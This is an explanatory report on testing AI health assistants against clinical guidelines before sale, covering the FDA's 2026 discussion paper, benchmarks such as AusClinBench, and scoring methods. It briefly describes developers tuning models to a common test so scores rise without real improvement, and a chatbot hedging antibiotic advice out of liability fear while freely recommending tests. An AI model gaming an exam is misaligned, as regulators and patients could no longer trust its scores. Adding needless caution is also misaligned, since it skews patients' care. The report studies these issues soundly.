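# Testing AI health assistants against clinical guidelines before they are sold, on the model of a medical licensing exam

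## What is proposed, and what it borrows from medicine and device law

An AI health assistant is software built on a generative AI model that answers health questions or advises on care, for patients or clinicians. Under one proposal, a regulator would allow an assistant to be sold only after it passed an exam made up of test cases. The correct answers would come from clinical guidelines, the published recommendations that doctors work from. The proposal borrows the exam from medical licensing and the requirement for approval before sale from medical device law.

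Suppose a company wants to sell an assistant that advises people with chest pain. The regulator, or a body working for it, writes several hundred cases from the chest pain guideline that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology published in 2021. One case describes a 58-year-old who has had twenty minutes of chest pressure, with sweating and nausea. The answer key requires the assistant to tell that person to call an ambulance. Another describes a person who has had soreness for three weeks, but only when pressing on one rib. For that case, the answer key accepts advice to make an ordinary appointment. The assistant answers every case, and the regulator compares its score with a pass mark fixed beforehand, say 90%. The company may sell the assistant if it passes, and otherwise can improve it and try again. These figures are illustrative, since no regulator is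 known to have chosen any.

### Why the question has come up

More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a feature that connects the chatbot to a user's medical records. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published at the start of the year, reports that healthcare accounted for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, that one in four of the chatbot's 800 million regular users raised it in a given week, and that over 40 million people did so every day.

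These figures are OpenAI's count of its own traffic, and they are generous. The health questions listed in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) include how to navigate insurance and build healthier habits, so only some of those 300 million people want an answer that a clinical guideline could settle. Survey figures from 2024 provide a rough outside check. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites KFF, a health policy organisation, as finding that about one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month. That would be somewhat over 40 million people in the United States alone, before most of the recent growth.

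General-purpose chatbots reach these users without pre-market review, in which a regulator assesses a medical device before its maker may sell it. Under US law, whether a product counts as a device depends largely on the purpose its maker states, and OpenAI describes its health feature as supporting professional care, not replacing it. Chen and colleagues call the guardrails that developers build into their own models self-imposed substitutes for formal regulation.

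Those guardrails affect care. Chen and colleagues ran a randomised trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China, in which some patients were given access to a chatbot before seeing the doctor. Only 17% of the patients given access used it, but as a group they were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive any prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, from a baseline of 23%. In the conversation logs, the chatbot attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability, because a bad drug recommendation can lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing.

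It is unclear whether the patients were better or worse off. Overuse of antibiotics is well documented, and patients in the trial showed no sign of worse short-term outcomes. But at this hospital, at least, a chatbot's tendencies influenced prescriptions, and a technology company had chosen those tendencies. An exam based on guidelines would let health authorities and medical societies decide what counts as good advice, though only for the questions on the exam.

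### Guidelines, benchmarks and products

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for care published by a health authority or a professional body. A panel of specialists reviews the research on a condition, writes recommendations and usually grades each one on its strength (how firmly the panel thinks clinicians should follow it) and on the quality of the evidence behind it. The American heart societies grade strength from class 1 (should be done) to class 3 (no benefit, or harmful), and evidence from level A (good randomised trials) to level C (limited data or expert opinion). The World Health Organization and many other bodies use a system called GRADE, which has strong and conditional recommendations and four levels of certainty in the evidence, from high to very low.

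A recommendation's grades for strength and evidence often differ. In the 2021 chest pain guideline, the recommendation to record and read an electrocardiogram within ten minutes of a patient's arrival has the top grade for strength but a low one for evidence, and few ethics committees would approve a trial that deliberately delayed the test. Strength matters more for an exam, because a strong recommendation gives an item (a single question or case) a clear correct answer. When a recommendation is weak, good doctors may reasonably do different things, and an answer key that accepts only one of them would mark sound advice as wrong.

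A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of test questions with a scoring method, used to measure an AI system. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a law-blog analysis about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), summarises the agency's working definition, which adds that a benchmark measures performance at a specific point in time. The timing matters because a maker may change its software the following week. Multiple-choice answers can be scored against a list of correct letters, while free-text answers need a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. A guideline-derived benchmark takes its correct answers from clinical guidelines or official health rules. Many medical benchmarks do not. OpenAI, for example, works with hundreds of physicians who write scenarios and rubrics, and the standard is those physicians' judgement of a strong response.

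The exam could test either the foundation model or the final product. A foundation model is the general-purpose AI model underneath a product, often made by a different company from the one selling the product. The final product is the assistant as users meet it, with its instructions, search tools and safeguards around the model. Two companies can build chest pain assistants on the same foundation model, and one assistant may send every caller to hospital while the other reassures too many, just because the companies wrote different instructions. A single product can also use more than one model. When OpenAI launched its health feature in July 2026, free users' health conversations ran on a model called GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users had access to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lenz, the FDA's current thinking is to evaluate the final product. That seems right, since a score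 for the model alone leaves out everything the seller has added, but it means many more exams.

### How the US reviews devices and examines doctors

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk, and those that need its review reach the market by three main routes. Most take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate, and can often do so with laboratory tests and no clinical trial. If a device of low or moderate risk is novel and so has no predicate, its maker can file a De Novo request, and the FDA assesses the device on its own merits. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category with rules for later devices of the same type, whose makers can use the first device as their predicate. The riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators,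 need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, and most of them do not use generative AI.

On all three routes, the maker generally proposes the tests and the results that would count as success, and the FDA judges whether they suffice. There is no common exam that every applicant must take. Device law can include numeric pass marks, though. When the FDA granted Dexcom's De Novo request for a continuous glucose monitor in 2018, it wrote minimum accuracy figures into the rules for the new category, and later monitors of that type have to meet them. Glucose readings are easier to test than advice about chest pain because they can be checked against a laboratory value.

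In the United States, doctors with an MD degree take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts, called Steps. Step 1 covers the science underlying medicine, and Step 2 covers diagnosis and the management of patients. Step 3, which most candidates take during their first years of hospital training, tests whether they can manage patients without supervision. It includes simulated cases that unfold on screen as the candidate orders tests and treatments. Candidates once had to examine actors playing patients as well, but the organisers suspended that part in 2020 and later dropped it, so candidates now take the whole exam on a computer. To get a licence from a state medical board, a candidate also needs a medical degree and a period of supervised training. Language models have scored above the usual pass mark on USMLE-style questions since around the start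 of 2023, but no state board has licensed one on that basis.

### Benchmark, pass mark, licence

News coverage tends to conflate three things: a published research benchmark, a pass mark required by law, and a licence to practise. A good score on a research benchmark has no legal effect. The developer may advertise it, but a developer with a bad score may still sell its product. If the law required a pass mark, a developer could sell a product only after it passed. A licence to practise goes further because it gives its holder the right to treat patients and imposes duties, and a board can take it away.

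There are many benchmarks for health AI. OpenAI reported that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on its HealthBench Professional test, but no law required the models to reach a minimum score before launch.

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to legally require a pass mark on a guideline-based exam. The closest thing is FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which raises the idea of an assessment inspired by how physicians train and qualify. FDA states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the policy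 itself was still to come as of early November.

Licensing is less clear-cut, and the states are ahead of the federal government. Utah has authorised AI prescribing twice, each time for one narrow task. It first became the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, in a pilot with a system called Doctronic. By July the state's own medical board wanted the pilot stopped, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). In the autumn Utah authorised an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case (WBAP, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026).

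Bills to license a company outright as an AI provider of care failed in Idaho and Iowa this year, and the Cicero Institute, the policy group behind them, posted a revised model bill in September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). In Congress, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in January 2025 that would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The bill went to a House committee, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025).

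There is also resistance to the idea. In October 2025 California enacted a law that forbids developers to use any wording or design implying that an AI system's care comes from a licensed professional. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, has adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, which it explains in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. Yet the AMA also uses the word "licensure" for AI in a governance framework it published in October, where a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic defines the term as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity". Utah's acne permission is arguably a licence by that definition, though it is far from a licence to practise medicine in the ordinary sense. Much of the argument over "licensing AI" is between people using the word in these two senses.

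People disagree about what to require, and fall into roughly three overlapping camps. Supporters of an entrance exam want a common minimum that every product must reach before sale, usually followed by some testing in realistic care. Supporters of full licensing think the exam is the least important part of how societies come to trust doctors, and also want supervised practice, limits on scope and a means of discipline. A third camp would rely on device review, clinical trials and monitoring after sale. Some in this camp doubt that the exam is a new idea. Lenz argues that the FDA's proposed steps essentially describe verification and validation, the checks that device makers already carry out.

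## How clinical guidelines are turned into test questions

Much of a clinical guideline is background and evidence, so the test writers first pick out the instructions to clinicians. They then work out which patients each instruction covers and describe such a patient without giving away the answer. The chest pain guideline from NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, is a convenient example because several of its recommendations depend on facts that are easy to check, such as how many hours ago the pain stopped.

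### One recommendation, step by step

The question writers first choose a guideline. It has to apply in the country where the company will sell its product, be current, and make recommendations firm enough to give a single right answer. NICE's *Recent-onset chest pain of suspected cardiac origin* (2010) still seems current, though it was last updated in 2016. NICE reviewed it in 2019, found no new evidence that affected the recommendations, and still listed that review as the latest in May 2026.

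Next the writers extract a recommendation with all its conditions. In recommendation 1.2.1.7, NICE advises emergency referral to hospital for people with a suspected acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina) who have chest pain now. It advises the same for those who are now pain-free but had chest pain in the last 12 hours, if an electrocardiogram (ECG) is abnormal or unavailable. The writers also need the neighbouring recommendations, which give the right answers for patients who fall just outside this one. The last row below follows GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors that restates the NICE rules.

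| Patient with a suspected acute coronary syndrome | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Pain now | Emergency referral to hospital |
| No pain now, pain in the last 12 hours, ECG abnormal or unavailable | Emergency referral to hospital |
| No pain now, pain in the last 12 hours, ECG normal | Urgent same-day assessment |
| Last pain 12 to 72 hours ago | Urgent same-day assessment |
| Pain gone, but signs of complications such as fluid on the lungs | Hospital assessment, with the urgency left to the clinician |
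| Last pain more than 72 hours ago, no complications | Detailed clinical assessment |

The test writers then write a case to which the recommendation applies. For example, a 61-year-old man comes to a GP surgery at three in the afternoon. At nine that morning he had 25 minutes of tight pain across his chest, spreading to his left arm, and he was sweating. He feels fine now. The surgery's ECG machine is broken. The correct answer is emergency referral, and the case is a fair test because the man's recovery makes a slower response tempting.

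Changing one fact produces a near-miss, a case that resembles the first but falls outside the recommendation. If the ECG machine works and the trace is normal, the correct answer becomes urgent same-day assessment. The answer is the same if the pain stopped 30 hours ago. If it stopped four days ago and he has no complications, the GP should carry out a detailed clinical assessment. Without near-misses, an assistant that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would score 100%.

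Assistants can apply a recommendation to a patient it doesn't cover. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), a paper critical of medical AI's reliance on guidelines, discusses a published answer from OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors. The answer cited a 2018 American guideline to recommend a statin for a 37-year-old man, but the recommendation it relied on starts at age 40.

A near-miss is a case that falls just short of a guideline's threshold, and the right one depends on who will use the product. Someone using a chatbot at home has no ECG, and without one NICE's rule treats any suspicious chest pain in the last 12 hours as an emergency, so a near-miss that relies on a normal ECG can't be used. NICE writes for clinicians, so the question writers also have to reword its advice for patients. Changing "refer to hospital as an emergency" to "call an ambulance" is sensible, but it is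 the writers' own interpretation.

Clinicians should then check every case and its answer key, partly to find answers that follow from the text but that a good doctor might not give. The chest pain guideline seems to produce one. If the man's pain stopped 20 hours ago and his ECG is abnormal, the emergency rule no longer covers him, because it applies to pain-free patients only if they had pain in the last 12 hours. Read literally, the guideline calls for same-day assessment. Many doctors would call an ambulance because of the abnormal ECG, so the reviewers should either drop the case or accept both answers.

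The last step is to choose a scoring method. With fixed-answer scoring, the assistant picks from a fixed list, here perhaps four levels of urgency, and a computer compares its choice with the key. With a rubric, the assistant answers in its own words, so the grader can catch an answer that correctly sends the man to hospital but tells him to drive himself. However, each added criterion needs its own source, or it rests on its writer's opinion.

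A test can also score the reasoning that leads to the answer. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 42,353 cases, each with a reference pathway, from 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines. The model is given the guideline and scored on whether its reasoning follows the guideline's sequence of decisions. For the man in the surgery, the model would have to establish when the pain stopped and what the ECG shows before choosing where to send him.

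### AusClinBench

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) takes the fixed-answer approach. Epstein, a general practitioner at Monash University in Melbourne, wrote 142 questions from Australian guidelines and official schedules. Most concern rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and for whom, and few require a diagnosis. For each question, Epstein recorded the source, the date, and the exact sentence that supports the correct answer. Epstein made 30 questions public and keeps the other 112 unpublished so that developers cannot train on them.

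| Domain | Questions | Held out | Accuracy without the rule, all models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare billing | 52 | 40 | 64.8% |
| Immunisation and screening | 33 | 28 | 87.6% |
| Authority to prescribe subsidised medicines | 24 | 19 | 56.0% |
| Triage red flags | 20 | 16 | 79.3% |
| Duties to the professional regulator | 13 | 9 | 77.7% |

Each of 28 models answered every question twice between July and October 2026. In the "blind" condition, it received only the case and the question. In the "rule-supplied" condition, it also received the clause Epstein had used to write the answer key. Models filled in named fields, and every field had to match the key exactly. They could also decline to answer. In one public item, a practice wants to put three genuine Google reviews by patients on its website, and the model must state whether this is legal and give the maximum fine for an individual.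 The law prohibits it, and the maximum fine is 60,000 Australian dollars. Twelve of the 28 models got both parts right in the blind condition, and all 28 did when given the clause.

Blind accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro. Epstein also counted confident errors, which are wrong answers given when the model could have declined. These ranged from 6.6% for Astra Pro to 47.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. Models with different accuracy can have similar confident-error rates. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 54.7% of questions correctly and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 72.8%, but their confident-error rates were 24.8% and 25.0% because Haiku declined a fifth of the time. (Haiku ran through a different service, which may have affected how often it declined.) A model like Haiku could be useful in a product that passes declined questions to a human.

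Models failed mostly because they did not recall the rule. Of 791 pairs of answers with at least one wrong, 684 (86%) were wrong without the guideline clause and right with it. Another 81 were wrong both times, and 26 were wrong only with the clause. Every model scored at least 90% when given the clause. Some clauses contained the answer word for word, which made those questions easy, but on the other questions 81% of the failed pairs were still wrong only without the clause. In a smaller July experiment, ten models could search the web but were not given the clause, and all ten improved, to between 84% and 95%. A model's score without any reference material is therefore a poor measure of a product that looks things up, which is a good reason to test the final product.

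A few questions remained difficult even when models were given the relevant rule. One depended on a clause that allowed for "exceptional circumstances", and 13 of 28 models answered that there was no exception despite having read the clause. On five immunisation questions, the guideline deliberately gives no directive, and the right answer was to acknowledge that. Models gave a directive in 115 of 140 blind answers.

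Epstein proposes that regulators require any model used in a clinical product to meet a minimum standard on local rules. AusClinBench could not yet serve as that standard. One doctor wrote all the answer keys, and the independent review Epstein plans has not happened. Billing makes up 37% of the questions, and no clinicians have taken the test for comparison.

### Cases written by software

A single doctor can write 142 questions, but that is too few to cover medicine. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan and colleagues (2026) list earlier benchmarks with even narrower scope, including one with 25 questions about five recommendations and another with 135 questions from 20 cases. They argue that experts cannot feasibly evaluate every new model against every recommendation because too many of both appear each year. The larger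 benchmarks therefore use AI to write the cases.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for turning clinical guidelines into test questions. The team, mostly from Google Research, worked with the publisher of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. It has one monograph per condition, which condenses guidelines and research and adds expert opinion where evidence is limited. The team used 436 monographs, 354 in American editions and 82 in matching International ones.

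A Gemini model first converts each monograph's treatment section into a decision tree. Each branch is a state the patient might be in, and each path ends in a treatment plan. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, one path leads an unstable patient to an electric shock that resets the rhythm, and another leads a stable outpatient to tablets that control heart rate and prevent clots. Simple rules check that the tree has no loops and that every path ends in a plan. AI checks also compare the tree with the monograph and reject anything the monograph does not contain, even if it is medically correct.

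The model then writes two to four cases for each path, including atypical and borderline ones. A second round of checks determines whether the facts of a case fit only the intended path and whether the case gives away its answer. If a case fails, the model tries again, up to five times. The pipeline generates cases on diagnosis, tests and complications in a similar way, but from lists instead of trees. It produced 32,621 cases, and the researchers drew a core set of 3,200 from these, 800 in each category.

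Two more sets of questions cover points on which guidance differs. For the first, the software compared the American and International editions and wrote 731 cases, with a separate answer key for each edition. One case describes a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The American edition recommends a statin for her, as it does for nearly everyone with diabetes aged 40 to 75. The International edition does not, because it follows NICE, which starts routine treatment at a 10% risk.

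The second set, of 630 cases, tests whether a model knows recently changed advice. In 2025 the American heart societies lowered, from 10% to 7.5%, the ten-year risk at which a person with mildly raised blood pressure should start medication, and adopted a new risk calculator. In one case, the software gave a 57-year-old man a risk of 8.4%, between the two thresholds. He should now start medication as well as change his diet and habits, which was all the old guidance recommended.

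Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven Gemini models from the smaller tiers. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded all the answers, including its own, on a four-point scale. The figures below are the share of answers that earned the top grade.

- On the core set, the share rose from 71.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 83.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models did best on diagnosis and complications and worst on treatment. Major errors, such as an unsafe dose or a missed emergency, stayed below 1%.
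- Web search added only 0.8 percentage points on average. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had the whole correct monograph it reached 92.4%, and with just the relevant section 96.2%.
- On the regional set, models scored 11.1 points higher with the American keys than with the International ones. The matching edition roughly halved the gap.
- On the freshness set, models averaged 70.9% unaided. The updated monograph raised that by 15 points. The superseded one pushed every model below its unaided score.

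The gap between the full monograph and the excerpt again comes from near misses, rules that almost fit the patient. In one case, a patient with back pain has measurable weakness in the foot, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. Given the full monograph, the model usually held off on the scan because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. The results with superseded monographs are more worrying for anyone selling an assistant with its own library of guidelines, because an outdated library can make the product perform worse than it would with no library.

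No specialist wrote or checked each case individually. Gemini models extracted the rules, wrote the cases and marked the answers, and Gemini models were also tested. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap could bias the results. So neither this benchmark nor AusClinBench has yet had the full independent clinical check that a legally binding exam would need.

### Fixed answers and rubrics

Fixed-answer scoring takes few resources and is repeatable, but it can mark correct answers wrong over trivial differences in form. In an early version of AusClinBench, models lost marks for writing "the entire limb" when the key was "entire_limb", and for typing the wrong kind of dash. Epstein added a list of options to eleven such questions. Failures in both conditions fell from 168 to 77 after the main round of changes, and blind accuracy on one question rose from zero to 96%. Part of that gain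 may have come from recognising an answer being easier than producing one, and the results cannot separate this from the effect of fairer scoring.

Rubrics avoid the wording problem and can cover a whole management plan, but they tend to reward long answers. Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that their scoring penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests or referrals, and that a language model can list every test with no extra effort. In the trial at a Chinese hospital described earlier, a chatbot recommended tests almost without reservation. An exam marked this way could lead products to recommend even more tests, unless the rubric also deducts points for unnecessary recommendations.

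Doctors rather than guidelines supplied the rubric criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench Professional. Kaul and Khurshid checked its 1,135 criteria against guidelines and other authoritative documents, using an AI model and manual checks. After setting aside 150 criteria about things like formatting, they found a supporting passage for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%, which they lowered to 86% to allow for errors. The cited document didn't address the point for 67 criteria, described a gap in the evidence for 9, and contradicted only 28.

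The overlap is large, although a supporting passage does not prove that the doctor had it in mind, and a search for support will tend to find some. Kaul and Khurshid find this overlap disappointing because they think that doctors facing an abstract grading task may defer to documents instead of drawing on their own experience. For exam designers it is fairly good news, because a test written from guidelines would apparently agree with one written by a panel of doctors on most clinical points, and the guideline version would have a citation for each point.

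### Is a guideline good enough to be the answer key?

Guidelines can conflict, as the statin case shows. Conflicts between countries are manageable because each regulator has authority in only one country and can name the guideline that applies there. Answer keys based on local guidelines may even be the main reason to have a national exam. On an AusClinBench question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, 8 of 28 models gave an antibiotic dose from another country's guidance. When two medical societies in the same country disagree, the conflict is harder to resolve because someone has to choose between them.

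Guidelines also change. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the publisher revised 283 of the American monographs that Bergamaschi and colleagues used. Their software found changes of clinical substance in 140, about 40% of the American set. Epstein's AusClinBench also had a question with an outdated answer. It asks how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive antibiotics after rheumatic fever. The original answer key, based on a 2017 review, said at least ten years, but the Australian guideline had cut this to five in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer, and eight were marked right for giving the outdated one. An automated check that re-read the sources missed the error, presumably because the 2017 article still contained the sentence that the key was based on.

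Patients with several diseases pose a deeper problem, because most guidelines cover one disease at a time. Kaul and Khurshid use the published case of an 87-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat and heart failure. She was taking diltiazem, which can make the ankles swell, and furosemide, which was prescribed for the swelling but was lowering her potassium. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem, cut the furosemide and simplified her medication, and she improved. OpenEvidence's plan, which it described as guideline-directed, was to raise the furosemide and add two more drugs.

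OpenEvidence also fell short of the guidelines here, which makes the example a little less damaging than it looks. The patient's heart was by then pumping weakly, and American heart failure guidelines already advise against diltiazem in that situation. ChatGPT for Clinicians did recommend stopping the drug, though it too missed that the drug was causing the swelling. Spotting a chain of side effects like this takes reasoning about one patient's history, and a question writer would probably struggle to derive such a case from a list of recommendations.

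Good doctors also depart from guidelines on purpose. NICE tells readers that they do not have to apply its recommendations and should consider each patient's needs and preferences. According to Kaul and Khurshid, following a guideline can help to clear a doctor in an American malpractice case, but departing from one is not in itself evidence of negligence. An exam that marked every departure as wrong would hold software to a stricter standard than doctors. Large studies cited in the same paper found that doctors' adherence to guidelines was only 55% to 60%. Nobody knows how much of the shortfall is due to good judgement and how much to ignorance or haste.

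Guidelines still have advantages that other answer keys lack. Anyone can read NICE's recommendations and dispute a mark. Guidelines are also dated, so Epstein could establish that the rheumatic fever key was wrong and when it had become wrong. They are already used to judge clinicians in malpractice cases and in studies of the quality of care. Bergamaschi and colleagues call reference works like BMJ Best Practice a shared baseline, but accept that adherence to them is an imperfect proxy for good care. Their own benchmark is less open, however, because the publisher licenses the monographs and the researchers cannot release the cases.

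The objections have little force against the question about the man with the broken ECG machine, where the recommendation is firm and its conditions are explicit, but they have a great deal of force against the one about the 87-year-old woman. A careful exam would therefore contain many cases like his, accept more than one answer where the guideline is weak or gives no recommendation, and leave cases like hers to another kind of test. Such an exam would cover only part of medicine, probably the easier part.

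Kaul and Khurshid would prefer answer keys based on what happened to real patients, especially in randomised trials. In principle that is better, because such a key could reward an assistant for being right when the guideline is wrong. But among the 4,609 published evaluations they considered, they found only 16 reusable benchmarks about treatment that drew on real outcomes, and none used randomised trials. For now, the realistic alternative to a guideline is a panel of doctors. Judging by HealthBench Professional, they would mostly write down what the guidelines already contain.

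## The case for an entrance exam

One reason for an exam is that nobody can test an AI health assistant on everything people might ask it. A program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays takes one kind of image and answers yes or no, so its maker can collect a thousand X-rays with known diagnoses and count the mistakes. But people can type anything to an assistant. If chest pain cases differed in only twenty facts, each with two possible values, there would be over a million different cases, and each patient could describe the pain in many ways. The assistant may also answer the same message differently the next day.

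The FDA makes much the same argument in its August discussion paper. The agency says that device makers have traditionally tested a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but that generative AI may have too many of both for this to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

Medicine has never been able to test doctors on every case they will see. Step 2 of the US licensing exam has roughly 300 questions, and a doctor who passes will go on to see tens of thousands of patients. Examiners infer from the candidate's answers that they can cope with the rest. The FDA also compares testing AI devices to examining doctors. In a passage quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the agency writes that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input".

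An exam predicts performance in practice only if a candidate who handles the sampled cases will also handle similar ones. That is a reasonable assumption for doctors, since someone who recognises a heart attack in one description will usually recognise it in another. The assumption is less safe for language models. When Epstein reworded 15 of the AusClinBench questions in July, the ten models' answers stayed consistent between 67% and 93% of the time. Fifteen questions is a very small sample, but the result suggests that an exam for software should word the same question in several ways, which examiners of doctors rarely need to do.

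Supporters also want scores that they can compare. In device review today, each maker generally proposes its own tests. If one company reports 94% on its own cases and a rival reports 91% on different ones, the rival's product may still be better, because its cases may have been harder. A common exam would remove that doubt. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues that it would let reviewers compare scores across applications. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells regulatory and engineering work to companies whose products would take such an exam. The exam would be particularly useful for the 510(k) route, because a maker could show directly that a new device is equivalent to an older one by comparing their scores on the same test.

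A developer can tune its model to a common test, though, so that the score rises without the model getting better at the job. According to the FDA's summary of a November 2024 advisory committee meeting, a speaker named Badano said that benchmarking allows large-scale comparisons but risks this problem, known as overfitting.

### What the FDA has published

The discussion paper of 18 August 2026 is 30 pages long and has 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it sets no pass mark. The FDA says the paper does not communicate what evidence the agency will expect in future applications or address whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Lenz thinks the suggestions about testing before sale would fit within existing processes.

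Binding requirements could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance documents came years later.

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based" and divides it into two stages. In the first, benchmarking, the maker runs its product through large numbers of test cases without involving patients. In the second, clinical confirmation, the maker checks that the product works with real patients' data or in realistic care. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) likens benchmarking to a board exam and clinical confirmation to supervised practice. A product's risk would determine how much of each it needs.

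### The two axes of risk

The FDA would judge risk on two scales. One describes what the software does and how independently it does it, and has four positions:

- It gives information without pointing to an action. The FDA's example is a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- It directs the user to an action, for example by strongly recommending emergency care.
- It takes an action itself, such as prescribing a drug, under a health professional's supervision.
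- It takes such an action entirely on its own.

The other scale describes how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. According to Innolitics, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software only gives information. For software that acts, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, which can cause fatal bleeding.

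Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk management standard that device makers already use, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The more independently software acts, the less chance anyone has to catch an error, so independence is a rough proxy for probability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the structure as "a meaningful conceptual advance" in its October comments to the agency, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

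The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree, so a health assistant's answer can become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Because conversations can drift from general information into instructions, the FDA is considering assessing realistic whole conversations. It is also asking whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer, and whether software for generalists is likewise riskier than software for specialists.

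The FDA also counts both false reassurance and false alarms as mistakes when software advises people on whether to seek care. If an assistant reassures someone who is having a heart attack, it delays their treatment. If it sends everyone to hospital, it causes unnecessary care and anxiety, and people eventually stop believing it.

An assistant that advises the public about chest pain would rank high on this grid because it directs action, its users are patients, and an error can kill. Most other products are harder to place. Covington lists three questions the grid leaves open: whether a given function is a medical device at all, how much evidence each region of the grid would require, and how the regions relate to the three risk classes in existing device law. A maker could therefore work out that its product is fairly risky and still not know what it has to do.

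### The ten elements

The law firm Wilson Sonsini divides the benchmarking stage into four areas. Safety, clinical proficiency and generalizability apply to devices generally, and the fourth area is for agentic devices, which plan and carry out several steps themselves. Innolitics breaks these areas down into ten elements. The last column below is an assessment of how much of the answer key a guideline could supply.

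| Area | Element | What a test would look for | Could guidelines supply the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Sending people to urgent care when they need it, and only then | Mostly, from referral rules and warning signs |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resisting manipulation and drift, without refusing reasonable requests | No, the limits come from the product's intended use |
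| Safety | Expressing uncertainty and deferring | Avoiding false confidence on disputed or outdated points | Partly, where a guideline makes a weak recommendation or none |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current recommendations, contraindications, drug interactions | Yes, along with official drug information |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Asking the right follow-up questions, not settling on a diagnosis too early | Partly, since the conditions in a rule show which facts matter |
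| Clinical proficiency | Calculation and measurement | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | Mostly, for doses |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, no coercion, no encouragement to over-rely on the software | Hardly at all |
| Generalizability | Robustness | The same answer when a tester repeats or rewords a question | Yes, by reusing the answer key |
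| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Equal quality across populations, dialects and levels of literacy | Yes, by reusing the key, except where the rule itself differs by group |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting safely | Noticing tool errors, stopping for human approval before irreversible steps | Little, beyond the correct final action |

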